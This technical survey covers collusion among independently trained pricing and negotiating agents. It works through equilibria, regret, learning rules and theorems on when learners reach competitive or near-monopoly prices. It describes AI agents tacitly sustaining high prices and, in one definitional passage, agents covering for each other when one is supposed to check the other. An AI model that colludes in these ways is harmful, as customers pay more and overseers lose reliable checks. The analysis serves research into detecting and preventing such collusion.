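# Collusion and Coordination among Independently Trained or Deployed Agents in General-Sum Games

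## Games with mixed interests, coordination and collusion

Software agents now set prices, place bids and negotiate on behalf of people and firms. When agents that belong to different parties meet, their interests usually align in part and conflict in part. For example, two sellers would both like prices to be higher, but each would also like to undercut the other. Researchers who study collusion and coordination among such agents use game theory, economics and machine learning to learn which outcomes the agents settle on, who is worse off as a result, and whether different rules or different agents would have led to different outcomes.

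In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, the economist Joseph Harrington (2018) imagines two online booksellers with identical stock. The manager of one, unhappy with her margins, adopts a program that experiments with pricing rules to find the most profitable one. The manager of the other has recently done the same. Neither manager knows about the other's program or understands their own. Profits dip a little, then prices and profits rise, and both managers happily keep the software without having agreed to anything. Harrington assumes this outcome, but Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, later produced a very similar result in simulation.

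The booksellers are independent in both training and deployment, but agents can be independent in one way without the other. Parties train their agents independently when each fits its own agent to its own objective, with no common training run or reward. They deploy independently when each decides alone which agent to use. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) assumes both, with two companies that separately train systems to negotiate for them and then release them without coordinating. Two sellers who rent the same language model deploy independently, but a single developer trained both of their agents. Independently trained agents may also learn from interacting with each other, since a pricing program can go on learning after its release, from profits that depend on what its rival is learning at the same time.

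### Games and their equilibria

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. In a zero-sum game such as chess, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the two have nothing to coordinate on. In a general-sum game, a player's gain need not equal the others' loss, so players can have common interests as well as opposed ones.

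Harrington reduces the booksellers' problem to a choice between a high and a low price. Each cell below gives A's profit first and B's second.

| | B: high price | B: low price |
|---|---|---|
| A: high price | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A: low price | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own strategy. This game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Its only equilibrium is for both sellers to set low prices, although both would be better off if both set high prices.

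The low price earns more than the high price whatever the rival does. It earns 4 rather than 3 if the rival prices high, and 2 rather than 1 if the rival prices low. The low price therefore strictly dominates the high price, which is called a dominated strategy. In larger games, one can remove every dominated strategy, then remove any that have become dominated in the smaller game, and continue until none remain. Economists call this repeated elimination of dominated strategies. In a finite game the process always stops, and it sometimes leaves a single outcome.

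Often, though, it removes nothing at all. In the game known as Bach or Stravinsky, two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers:

| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Bach | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Both joint outings are Nash equilibria. A third equilibrium, in which each player picks its own favourite with probability 3/5, is poor because the players choose different outings 52 percent of the time and earn only 1.2 each on average.

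A coin that both players can see would do much better. Heads means Bach and tails means Stravinsky, neither player gains by ignoring the coin, and each earns 2.5 on average. This is a correlated equilibrium, a concept that Robert Aumann introduced in 1974: a distribution over joint actions such that a player told only its own part has no reason to do anything else. Formally, for every player $i$, every action $a_i$ that the player might hear and every alternative $b_i$,

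$$\mathbb{E}[u_i(a_i,a_{-i}) \mid a_i] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[u_i(b_i,a_{-i}) \mid a_i],$$

where $u_i$ is the player's payoff and $a_{-i}$ stands for what the others do. The traffic light is the familiar example, which *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) uses: it picks at random between "you stop, I go" and the reverse, and a driver who sees green does well to go, knowing that the cross street has red. A mediator can play the part of the light, but players can also correlate their actions through a common cause, such as similar training, without anyone advising them.

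Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial proposed a weaker condition in 1978. In a coarse correlated equilibrium no player gains by committing to one fixed action before it hears its recommendation:

$$\mathbb{E}[u_i(a)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[u_i(b_i,a_{-i})] \quad \text{for every fixed action } b_i.$$

The only difference, as *Correlated optimin* (2026) puts it, is whether the player considers deviating after the recommendation or before. That sounds like a technicality. A small game constructed for the purpose shows that it is not:

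| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 4 |
| B | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, 1 |
| C | 4, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose a fair coin sends both players to A or both to B. A player that goes along earns 3. A player that commits in advance to C earns 4 or 1 with equal probability, an average of 2.5, and committing to A or to B earns only 1.5 on average. Going along is best, so the coin toss is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But it is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player that can wait for its instruction before deciding will hear "A", infer that its opponent is about to play A, and switch to C for a payoff of 4. C also strictly dominates A, so the example shows that a coarse correlated equilibrium can put weight on a strictly dominated action, which a correlated equilibrium never does. This difference matters for learning agents because some common learning rules guarantee only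 the coarse condition.

Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium (the special case in which the players' recommendations are independent), and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium if players may randomise (*A Lyapunov Optimization Approach to Repeated Stochastic Games*, 2013), so it has at least one equilibrium of each kind. The difficulty is nearly always that there are too many equilibria.

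### When coordination becomes collusion

Whether we should want the players to succeed depends on how their success affects people outside the game, whom none of these definitions mentions. The booksellers' table could also describe two villages fishing the same lake, with a modest catch in place of the high price and a heavy catch in place of the low one. The payoffs and the temptation would be the same. Most people would applaud the villages for solving a problem if they found a way to hold each other to modest catches. But when the booksellers hold each other to high prices, their customers pay more.

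*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) classifies failures on this basis. Agents miscoordinate when they share a goal but fail to act together. They are in conflict when they have different goals and fail to cooperate where we wanted them to. They collude when they cooperate where we wanted them to compete. In this report, collusion means coordination that benefits the players and either harms someone outside the group or breaks a rule the players were meant to follow. The rule-breaking condition covers cases that involve no customers, such as two agents covering for each other when one is supposed to check the other's work.

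The line between collusion and useful coordination can be hard to draw in practice. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, call this the boundary problem, and they worry that a sanction aimed at all coordination would deter useful coordination too. Drawing the line requires knowing who else the actions affect and by how much, which a payoff table for the players alone doesn't show.

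Economists and lawyers also divide collusion by how the parties bring it about. Explicit collusion rests on an agreement or on messages, as when executives meet to fix prices. Players sustain tacit collusion without either, by reacting to one another's observed actions. Competition law relies heavily on this distinction. Harrington argues that the booksellers' programs would not violate section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute against cartels, because the managers acted independently and there was no meeting of minds. He argues that courts look for communication because they cannot observe managers' strategies, and messages are the best available evidence of them. The distinction is less clear for software, because a price can serve as a signal and it is not obvious what counts as a message between two agents whose ways of communicating may differ greatly from ours.

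High prices alone do not establish collusion of either kind. Harrington, and later Calvano and colleagues, also require a scheme of reward and punishment, in which each firm keeps its price high because it expects its rivals to do the same if it does and to punish it if it does not. Prices can rise without such a scheme. In 2011 two simple pricing bots on Amazon reacted to each other's prices until both listed a biology textbook at $24 million, a price at which neither owner could expect to sell anything. Calvano and colleagues raise a similar doubt about a pioneering experiment by Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak, in which learning algorithms restricted output even when they had no memory and no concern for the future, and so could neither punish rivals nor be deterred by punishment. That looks like a failure to find the best strategy. The distinction matters because a firm would presumably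 replace software that was merely bad at its job, but would have good reason to keep software that colludes successfully.

### The standard test market

To tell high prices from competitive ones, an experimenter needs a market in which both can be calculated. Much of the research on pricing agents uses the one that Calvano and colleagues chose, a two-seller price game with logit demand. The sellers offer similar but not identical products and set prices at the same time, and each customer buys from one seller or from neither. With prices $p_1$ and $p_2$, seller $i$ serves the share

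$$s_i = \frac{e^{(a-p_i)/\mu}}{e^{(a-p_1)/\mu}+e^{(a-p_2)/\mu}+e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

of customers and earns $(p_i-c)\,s_i$. Here $a$ is the quality of the products, $a_0$ the appeal of buying nothing (the outside option), $c$ the cost of a unit, and $\mu$ a measure of how different the products seem to customers. As $\mu$ approaches zero the products become perfect substitutes and the slightest undercut takes the whole market. The usual values are $a=2$, $a_0=0$, $c=1$ and $\mu=0.25$.

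Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, sets out the two conditions that determine the benchmarks. A seller that maximises its own profit against its rival's price charges $c + \mu/(1-s_i)$. In the Nash equilibrium of the one-round game, both sellers do this, the price is about 1.473, and each seller serves 47 percent of customers and earns 0.223 per potential customer. A single owner of both products would charge $c + \mu/(1-2s)$ for each, where $s$ is each product's share of customers. The factor of 2 appears because the owner loses a sale only when a customer buys neither product, not when the customer switches between them. This gives the monopoly price of about 1.925 and a profit of 0.337 per product. Following an earlier experiment with language models, Garra multiplies quantities by 100, which turns 0.223 into 22.3 but does not change the prices.

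Raising the price from the Nash level to the monopoly level increases the share of customers who buy nothing from about 6 percent to 27 percent. Consumer surplus, calculated with the usual logit formula as $\mu$ times the logarithm of the denominator above, falls by 0.388 per customer. The two sellers' combined profit rises by only 0.229 per customer, so the remaining 0.159 is lost to customers and sellers alike.

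A seller is tempted to cheat because it can earn more by undercutting a rival that charges the monopoly price. With the rival's price held at 1.925, the same best-response condition gives a best undercut of about 1.66, which earns 0.412. The table shows a seller's own profit for these three prices, with the rival's price along the top.

| Own price | Rival at 1.925 | Rival at 1.662 | Rival at 1.473 |
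|---|---|---|---|
| 1.925 | 0.337 | 0.201 | 0.118 |
| 1.662 | 0.412 | 0.293 | 0.195 |
| 1.473 | 0.368 | 0.297 | 0.223 |

Repeated elimination makes short work of this game. The middle price beats the monopoly price in every column, so the monopoly price goes. The middle price itself survives the first round, because it is the best reply to a monopoly price, but with the first column gone the Nash price beats it in both of the others. Only 1.473 remains. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, prove the general version for symmetric sellers: if neighbouring prices on the grid lie no more than $\epsilon$ apart and the grid spans the Nash price, elimination removes every price more than $2\epsilon$ away from it. (They write the demand formula with the reciprocal of $\mu$, so the 0.25 used here corresponds to 4 in their notation.)

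A seller that competently maximizes only its profit in the current round has no reason to charge close to the monopoly price.

### Repetition and the folk theorem

Real sellers meet repeatedly, and a repeated game models this by having the players play the same one-round game over and over. A strategy is a rule for choosing an action based on what has happened so far. Players value later payoffs less. With a discount factor $\delta$ between 0 and 1, a payoff of 1 is worth $\delta$ now if it comes in the next round and $\delta^2$ if it comes in the round after that. In Harrington's example, $\delta=0.8$, so a dollar in the next round is worth 80 cents now and a dollar in two rounds is worth 64 cents.

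If the sellers' rules ignore history, repetition changes nothing and both price at the Nash level for ever. Suppose instead that each seller charges the monopoly price until somebody undercuts and the Nash price in every round after that, a strategy that economists call the grim trigger. A seller that stays in line earns 0.3375 in every round. A seller that undercuts earns 0.4117 once and 0.2229 from then on. Staying in line is at least as good when

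$$\frac{0.3375}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 0.4117 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,0.2229,$$

which rearranges to

$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{0.4117-0.3375}{0.4117-0.2229} \approx 0.39.$$

Calvano and colleagues report a threshold of about 40 percent for the same market. The threat is also credible, because once both sellers charge the Nash price, neither gains by charging a different one.

A threshold of 0.39 is very low, since a seller that reprices once a day and discounts the future at 5 percent a year has a discount factor of about 0.9999 per round. The threshold is still only about 0.65 if both sellers return to the monopoly price after a single round of punishment at the Nash price, and about 0.45 if they return after two. Impatience is therefore unlikely to prevent collusion between pricing programs, but the absence of other conditions may well do so. Idowu and colleagues list several from the economics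 of cartels: a small number of actors who meet repeatedly and can observe one another, clear mutual gains, high barriers to entry, the ability to detect cheating, and credible punishment. Most of these hold by construction in the simulated market, so results from it may not carry over to an actual industry.

Repetition can support other outcomes besides the monopoly price. Roughly stated, the folk theorem for two players is that any pair of average payoffs they could produce by some pattern of joint play is the result of some equilibrium of the repeated game, provided the players are patient enough and each gets more than the lowest payoff its opponent could hold it to. Versions of the theorem exist for players that remember only the last few rounds, as most pricing programs do.

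In the test market, the theorem allows many outcomes. If no seller may price below cost, the harshest thing a seller can do to its rival is to price at cost, and the rival can still earn about 0.069. Sufficiently patient sellers could therefore sustain the monopoly price, the Nash price, or a poor equilibrium in which both charge 1.20 and earn a little under 0.10 each. They could also sustain unequal arrangements in which one seller takes most of the gain. The theorem shows that collusion is possible but gives no reason to expect it.

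When a game has several equilibria, agents need a principle for choosing among them, and agents from different developers may use different principles. Stastny and colleagues illustrate this with an asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game, in which the payoffs are (4, 1) if both players attend one concert and (2, 2) if both attend the other. An agent trained to maximise the total payoff will insist on the first concert, while one trained to help whoever is worse off will insist on the second. An agent that maximises the product of the payoffs will prefer a coin toss between the two. All three principles are reasonable, but agents that follow different ones can fail to coordinate and get nothing. In simulations in *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), two agents of the same type each kept choosing their preferred concert and both earned zero, although the same behaviour got them the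 higher payoff against every agent that learned. People do not reliably reach the best equilibrium either. In laboratory games reviewed in *The Saga of KPR* (2017), subjects first aimed for the equilibrium with the highest payoff for everyone but settled on the safer one within a few rounds.

This difficulty gives customers some protection, because sellers trying to collude face it too. Two identical sellers have an obvious target, the monopoly price, but sellers with different costs must also settle how to divide the gain without discussing it.

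### Measuring collusion

Calvano and colleagues summarise an experiment by asking how far profits have moved from the competitive benchmark towards the monopoly one. The collusion index is

$$\Delta = \frac{\pi-\pi^N}{\pi^M-\pi^N},$$

where $\pi$ is the average profit per seller once behaviour has settled, $\pi^N$ the profit at the Nash price and $\pi^M$ the profit at the monopoly price. It is 0 under competition and 1 under full monopoly, and it goes below 0 when the agents undercut even the Nash price. In the test market the denominator is about 0.115, so sellers that each earn 0.28 have an index of 0.5.

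Some authors, including Garra, compute the index from prices instead, and the two versions can differ a lot. If both sellers charge 1.662, the profit index is 0.61 and the price index is 0.42. This is because profit hardly changes with price near the monopoly level, so sellers collect most of the extra profit well before they reach the monopoly price. In this report, the index is based on profits unless stated otherwise.

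Small positive values are weak evidence of collusion, because learning programs usually choose from a finite list of prices that may not include the exact Nash price. On the 15-price grid that Calvano and colleagues use, two sellers that round the Nash price up to the next available price score about 0.12.

The benchmarks must also be calculated for the market being studied. Garra adds a third seller that sets its price at random near the old Nash price, which lowers the Nash price for the two original sellers to about 1.389 and their monopoly price to about 1.563. A price of 1.45 is slightly below the Nash price in the original market but about a third of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price in the new one. If customers had to buy something, the Nash price would be 1.50 and the monopoly price would be infinite, so the index could not be computed.

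## Which equilibrium a learning rule reaches

Two competing pricing agents normally learn by trying prices, recording the profits and moving towards prices that have done well, rather than by calculating an equilibrium and playing it. The prices they settle on depend on the learning rule, which turns past profits into the next price. In the standard test market, some rules lead to the Nash price almost every time, while others raise profits most of the way to the monopoly level, even though the sellers are equally selfish.

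### External and internal regret

Theorists usually compare learning rules by their regret. Suppose that player $i$ has chosen the actions $a_i^1,\dots,a_i^T$ while its opponents chose $a_{-i}^1,\dots,a_{-i}^T$. External regret is how much more the player would have earned by always playing its best single action in hindsight:

$$R_i^{\text{ext}}(T)=\max_{b}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[u_i(b,a_{-i}^t)-u_i(a_i^t,a_{-i}^t)\right].$$

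Internal regret is how much more it would have earned by replacing one action with another wherever it played the first:

$$R_i^{\text{int}}(T)=\max_{a,b}\sum_{t:\,a_i^t=a}\left[u_i(b,a_{-i}^t)-u_i(a,a_{-i}^t)\right].$$

Swap regret allows a separate replacement for each action. With $n$ actions, swap regret is at least the internal regret and at most $n$ times as large, so if one becomes negligible per round, the other does too. Swap regret is also at least as large as external regret, because replacing every action with the same $b$ is one of the permitted swaps. A rule has "no regret" of a given kind if its average regret of that kind per round falls to zero or below as $T$ grows, whatever the opponents do.

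All these calculations hold the opponents' past actions fixed, although a different action might have changed what they did next. Suppose two sellers in the test market both hold the monopoly price because undercutting would set off the other's grim trigger. Neither has made a mistake, yet each has an external regret of 0.074 per round, because the best undercut would have earned 0.412 instead of 0.337 against the prices its rival actually charged. A seller with no external regret therefore cannot keep charging the monopoly price while its rival does too.

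The link to equilibrium is mostly bookkeeping. Count how often each joint action occurred in the first $T$ rounds and treat the frequencies as a distribution $\sigma_T$. Dividing external regret by $T$ gives

$$\max_b\; \mathbb{E}_{\sigma_T}[u_i(b,a_{-i})]-\mathbb{E}_{\sigma_T}[u_i(a)],$$

which is exactly the amount by which $\sigma_T$ violates the condition for a coarse correlated equilibrium. If this falls to zero for every player, the history of play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. Internal regret divided by $T$ is the same kind of gap, calculated only over the rounds in which the player chose a particular action. When it vanishes for every player, no player can gain by responding differently to any of its "recommendations", so the history approaches the set of correlated equilibria. In both cases it may wander within the set without ever settling on one point.

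The three-action game in which a coin sent both players to A or to B shows the difference. Suppose two learners alternate, both playing A in odd rounds and B in even ones. No fixed action would have earned either of them more, so neither has any external regret. But replacing A with C would have earned 4 instead of 3 in half of the rounds. That is an internal regret of 0.5 per round, so a learner with no internal regret could not keep alternating this way.

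In the test market, repeatedly eliminating strictly dominated prices leaves only prices close to the Nash price of 1.473. A correlated equilibrium puts no weight on the eliminated prices, so sellers with no internal regret must end up near the Nash price. Coarse correlated equilibria do not guarantee this.

### Multiplicative weights on three prices

Multiplicative weights is among the best-known rules with no external regret. The seller gives each price a weight of 1 and draws a price with probability proportional to its weight. It then works out what every price would have earned against the rival's actual price, and updates all the weights at once:

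$$w^{t+1}(p)=w^t(p)\,e^{\eta\, r^t(p)},$$

where $r^t(p)$ is the profit that price $p$ would have earned in round $t$ and $\eta$ is the learning rate. If profits lie between 0 and 1 and the designer tunes $\eta$ to the number of rounds, the average regret with $n$ prices is at most $\sqrt{\ln n/(2T)}$. That is about 0.001 for 15 prices and a million rounds.

Suppose both sellers use the rule with $\eta=1$ to choose among the three prices from the earlier profit table. To keep chance out of the example, each seller credits each price with its average profit against the rival's current mix of prices. In the first round, each price has probability one third, and the average profits are 0.219 for the monopoly price of 1.925, 0.300 for the undercut of 1.662 and 0.296 for the Nash price of 1.473. The new weights are $e^{0.219}=1.245$, $e^{0.300}=1.350$ and $e^{0.296}=1.345$. Dividing each weight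 by their sum gives the probabilities in the second row below.

| Rounds completed | 1.925 | 1.662 | 1.473 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 31.6% | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| 10 | 18% | 41% | 41% |
| 45 | 1% | 38% | 61% |
| 100 | 0% | 16% | 84% |
| 200 | 0% | 1% | 99% |

The weights reproduce the repeated elimination of prices from that table, although nobody programmed the elimination in. The weight on the monopoly price shrinks first. After ten rounds, the Nash price has more weight than the middle price, and the gap then widens.

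Nisan and Zerah ran the rule in the same market with 15 prices, a learning rate of 0.005 and a million rounds, and prices converged to the Nash level. At that rate, the three-price example would need about 40,000 rounds. Prices also converged to the Nash level with "follow the perturbed leader", which adds random noise to each price's total past profit and picks the price with the highest result. One might guess that having no external regret is enough to keep prices competitive.

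### High prices without external regret

Nisan and Zerah study a market where customers must buy from one of two sellers. They prove that for any price above the Nash price, however high, there are two learners with no external regret that both charge at least that much forever.

With the cost set to 0 and the price sensitivity set to 1, the Nash price is 2. The construction needs only two prices, a base price $p_L$ and a much higher bonus price $p_H$. The two sellers always charge the same price, which is $p_L$ with probability $p_H/(p_L+p_H)$ and $p_H$ otherwise, so the two prices contribute equally to profit.

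For example, with a base price of 3 and a bonus price of 30, the sellers both charge 3 in ten rounds out of eleven and 30 in the eleventh. They split the customers each time, so each seller earns 1.5 in an ordinary round and 15 in a bonus round, or 2.73 on average. A seller that instead commits to a single price near 2.7 wins some extra customers in ordinary rounds but gives up the 15 from the bonus round, and earns about 1.66 on average. If it commits to 26.75, the most profitable undercut of 30, it earns 25.75 in bonus rounds and almost nothing in the others, which averages 2.34. No fixed price beats 2.73, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium in which nobody ever charges less than 3. The same construction reaches a higher target price if that target becomes the base price and the bonus price is raised far enough.

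The arrangement has positive internal regret, because replacing 30 with 26.75 and leaving everything else unchanged raises profit by 10.75 in one round out of eleven.

Every coarse correlated equilibrium has some set of no-external-regret learners that will reproduce it, but those learners may be strange. The usual way to build them is to give all the players the same timetable, such as ten rounds at a price of 3 and one at 30, which each follows as long as the others do. If one departs, the rest switch permanently to an ordinary rule such as multiplicative weights, which keeps their regret low against any opponent. It is hard to see how agents trained by different parties would come to share a timetable. The proof also depends on customers who will pay 30 when both sellers charge it, since half of the profit comes from those rounds. So the result shows that low external regret does not guarantee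 competitive prices, but it gives little reason to expect ordinary learners to find such an arrangement.

### Learners that avoid dominated actions

Nisan and Zerah then look for a property that does guarantee competitive prices. Earlier work relied on mean-based learners, which almost never play an action whose average past reward is clearly below another's. That requirement is fragile. Multiplicative weights meets it with a constant learning rate but not with a shrinking one, which designers use when they don't know the number of rounds in advance. Rules with no internal regret never meet it.

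Their replacement asks for less. An action $a$ is $\delta$-dominated by $a'$ up to round $t$ if $a$ would have done at least as well as $a'$ in no more than a share $\delta$ of the rounds so far. In other words, $a$ has lost to the same alternative almost every time. A learner is *domination-avoiding* if, against any opponents and for any tolerance $\theta>0$, there is some $\delta>0$ such that for all large enough $T$

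$$\Pr\left[a^t \text{ is } \delta\text{-dominated up to } t\right]\le\theta,$$

where $t$ is a round picked at random from the first $T$. A learner can satisfy this while playing an action with a poor average, provided that the action wins now and then.

| Learning rule | Domination-avoiding? |
|---|---|
| Fictitious play (best reply to the rival's past frequencies) | Yes |
| Multiplicative weights with a shrinking rate | Yes |
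| Multiplicative weights, follow the perturbed leader and EXP3, restarted over periods that double in length | Yes |
| Any rule with no internal regret | Yes |
| A separate copy of any rule above for each of finitely many contexts | Yes |
| Rules with no external regret in general | Not necessarily |
| Q-learning that values later rounds | No |

EXP3 is a relative of multiplicative weights for sellers that see only the profit from the price they actually charged.

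The main theorem covers any finite game with any number of players. If all of them are domination-avoiding, the share of rounds in which they play an action that repeated elimination would remove falls to zero. The proof follows the same steps as the three-price example. An action that is worse than some alternative whatever the opponents play loses to that alternative in every round, so each player drops it, and the opponents then face it in a vanishing share of rounds. An action that was worthwhile only against the dropped one now loses in nearly all rounds, because the early rounds in which it won become a negligible part of the record. The players drop that action too, and the process continues until there are no more actions to eliminate.

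To apply this to prices, suppose the highest price still in use is well above the Nash price. The next price down on the grid then earns more against every remaining rival price. Nisan and Zerah only have to check this against a rival that also charges the highest price, because the case for a cut is stronger against a cheaper rival. A seller facing a cheaper rival has fewer customers, so it loses less by giving them all a discount. This rules out the highest price, then the next highest, and so on. The same reasoning applied to price rises rules out prices from the bottom up.

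The remaining prices lie within two grid steps of the Nash price. On the usual 15-price grid a step is about 0.04, so the bound alone would allow a collusion index of up to about a quarter. On finer grids the bound tightens towards one step, and the steps are smaller.

The theorem does not cover Q-learning agents, and Calvano and colleagues found that theirs usually ended with much of the monopoly profit. A Q-learner adds the profit it expects from later rounds to the current round's profit, so it can learn that undercutting earns more now but leads to a price war, and keep its price high. A domination-avoiding learner would abandon the high price, because in each single round it earns less than undercutting. Calvano and colleagues' agents also remember the last round's prices, but a domination-avoiding learner can do the same and still belong to the class, by running a separate copy of its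 rule for every possible last round. Nisan and Zerah compare domination-avoiding learners to children who fail the marshmallow test, and they regard this short-sightedness as the main limitation of the class, because "sufficiently clever" agents will not belong to it.

### Learners that test their beliefs

Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, study agents that look ahead. Each agent holds a belief about how its opponents act in every situation. In a repeated game, the situation is what everyone observed in the last $L$ rounds. Learning proceeds in long epochs, each with four steps.

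1. **Play.** Every agent follows one strategy for the whole epoch, namely the best reply to its belief with a little randomness added. "Best" refers to the discounted value of all future profits. Meanwhile the agent records its opponents' actions, or noisy signals of them.
2. **Test.** With some fixed probability, each agent runs a statistical test of whether its belief fits what it saw.
3. **Revise.** An agent that rejects its belief draws a new one at random. An agent whose belief passes usually keeps it, but with probability $\xi^{f(V)}$ it draws a new one anyway. Here $V$ is the discounted value it expects under its belief, $f$ is a positive increasing function and $\xi$ is a number between 0 and 1. An agent that is doing well therefore explores less.
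4. **Reply.** Each agent computes the best reply to its new belief, and the next epoch begins.

If every agent's beliefs roughly match what its opponents do, the agents' strategies form an approximate equilibrium of the repeated game, and without exploration the agents would never leave it. Wang and Wu find that as exploration and testing errors become very rare, the agents spend almost all of their time at the equilibria that maximise the lowest value of $f(V)$ among them. If all agents share the same $f$, these are the equilibria in which the worst-off agent does best.

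This max-min rule holds because a single agent can move the whole group out of an equilibrium. Once one agent adopts a belief that leads it to behave very differently, the other agents' beliefs can fail their tests too. All the agents then draw new beliefs, and the group may land in any equilibrium. How long an equilibrium lasts therefore depends on the agent most likely to leave it, which is the one with the lowest value.

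Suppose that $f(V)=V$ and $\xi=0.01$. In one equilibrium the players' values are 3 and 1, and in another both are 1.5. Exploration ends the first equilibrium about once in 100 tests, nearly always because of the player with value 1. It ends the second about once in 500 tests. If the agents are equally likely to reach either equilibrium, they spend five times as long in the second, although the first has the higher total value. With $\xi=0.0001$, they spend fifty times as long there.

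Stastny and colleagues' agents needed a principle for choosing among equilibria, whereas here the principle "help whoever is worse off" emerges from learning without anyone choosing it. Developers can still influence the result by giving their agent a lower $f$ than the others. That agent explores more readily, which steers the group towards equilibria that favour it, so a firm might well have reason to deploy one.

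Longer memory cannot lower the selected minimum if the other learning parameters stay the same. An agent that remembers three rounds can ignore the oldest and use any strategy based on the last two, so more memory can only add equilibria to the set from which the process selects. This result holds approximately for actual profits, because an agent's belief may differ slightly from what its opponents do.

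### When every long-run outcome is collusive

Wang and Wu apply the result to a Cournot market, in which firms choose quantities and the price falls as total output rises. They prove that every long-run outcome is collusive if the firms are patient enough, remember enough rounds and observe one another's output accurately enough, and the designers choose suitable learning parameters. The market must also have some combination of outputs that earns every firm more than the one-round Nash equilibrium. When the firms have identical costs and equal shares can maximise their joint profit, the collusion index can be made arbitrarily close to 1.

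In a very simple market, two firms produce at no cost, the price is 12 minus total output, and each firm chooses an output from 0 to 6 in steps of one half. In the Nash equilibrium, each produces 4 and earns 16. If each produced 3, they would split the monopoly profit and earn 18 apiece. A firm that cheats while the other still produces 3 does best by producing 4.5, which earns it 20.25 once.

Wang and Wu show that collusion is available by constructing a strategy with a temporary punishment. The firms restrict output until a signal fits neither the restricted outputs nor the Nash outputs, then play Nash for a fixed number of rounds and return to restricting output. In the example, a firm gains 2.25 by cheating and loses 2 in each round of punishment, so two rounds are enough to deter cheating if a profit in the next round is worth more than about 67 percent of the same profit now. The strategy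 only has to exist, and the agents do not have to discover it, because the selection result implies that the worst-off firm does at least about as well in whatever equilibrium the agents spend their time in as it would under this strategy.

"Collusive" means something fairly weak when the firms differ. Wang and Wu compare the lowest profit any firm earns in the long-run outcome with the lowest in the Nash equilibrium. If the Nash profits were 10 and 30, an outcome of 11 and 20 would count as collusive, although it leaves one firm much worse off. The claim of near-monopoly profit applies only to identical firms.

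These agents may also be poor models of independent ones. Each must know enough about the market to compute a best reply, all must begin and end their epochs together, and they must restart the game from an empty history to collect enough data. Wang and Wu list these requirements as limitations, along with the number of situations an agent must track. With two firms, 15 possible outputs each and no noise, an agent that remembers two rounds must track about 51,000 situations, and one that remembers three must track more than 11 million. The theorem also describes the limit in which exploration almost never happens. As exploration approaches that limit, the time agents take to leave a poor equilibrium grows without bound, so a market could change many times before they reach the long-run outcome.

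### Why the two theorems are compatible

Learning agents cannot collude under one theorem and must collude under the other. The change from prices to quantities does not explain this difference, because Nisan and Zerah's elimination result covers any finite game, including the one in which the price is 12 minus output. Against a rival that produces between 0 and 6, any output below 3 earns less than an output of 3, so both firms abandon those outputs. Once neither firm produces less than 3, any output above 4.5 earns less than an output of 4.5. Once neither produces more than 4.5, an output of 3 always earns less than an output of 3.5. Only 3.5, 4 and 4.5 survive. Domination-avoiding learners would therefore give up the collusive output of 3 in the same market where Wang and Wu's agents could settle on it.

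Wang and Wu's agents keep producing 3, although 4.5 would have earned 20.25 instead of 18 in every round so far. They expect two rounds of earning 16 to follow if they switch, and they take those rounds into account. A domination-avoiding learner compares only 20.25 with 18. Wang and Wu's agents both remember the past and are patient. The contextual learners show that memory alone is not enough for collusion, and patience would not help agents that could not react to the past.

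Much existing software belongs to the domination-avoiding class, and its members need nothing else in common. Wang and Wu's conditions are far more demanding. But Nisan and Zerah's guarantee also requires *every* seller to belong to the class, and independent firms have no way to ensure that.

### High prices without punishment

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) considers a seller that deploys a no-regret learner and a second seller that then chooses how to price against it. In the paper's simpler market, the cheaper seller gets all the demand, production costs nothing and customers pay up to 1. The monopoly price is 1, and competition would drive the price almost to 0.

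The second seller only needs to draw its price from the same distribution in every round, whatever its rival does. If it charges at least $p$ with probability $0.37/p$, for every $p$ between 0.37 and 1, the learner earns an average of 0.37 per round at any price in that range. The learner can sell every time at 0.37, half of the time at 0.74, or 37 percent of the time at just under 1. Shifting a little probability towards the highest prices makes a price just under 1 the learner's best choice, and the learner finds it. The second seller then undercuts the learner in the other 63 percent of rounds and also earns about 0.37 per round. Customers pay about 0.74 on average.

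That figure is $2/e$, which matches the numerical estimate by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues of how close to monopoly revenue the sellers get. The constants they prove are smaller, but they show that both sellers get a constant fraction of monopoly revenue whenever the first uses any no-regret learner and the second earns at least as much as it would from random prices. A similar result holds with logit demand. If the first seller has no swap regret, there is also a fixed price distribution for the second that makes the pair an equilibrium of the earlier game in which each firm chooses its algorithm. This equilibrium doesn't rely on threats by the second seller, because it never reacts to the first seller's prices.

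A learner without swap regret is domination-avoiding, so the second seller must be the one that fails the assumption of Nisan and Zerah's theorem. In about a quarter of rounds, it charges less than 0.5 while the learner charges nearly 1, when a price just below the learner's would have earned roughly twice as much or more. But if it always charged just below the learner's price, the learner would start to undercut it. The second seller gives up profit in the current round to keep the learner's price high, as a patient seller does, but its owner made the calculation only once, when choosing its price distribution. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that prices become competitive when both sellers in this market use multiplicative weights or another mean-based rule.

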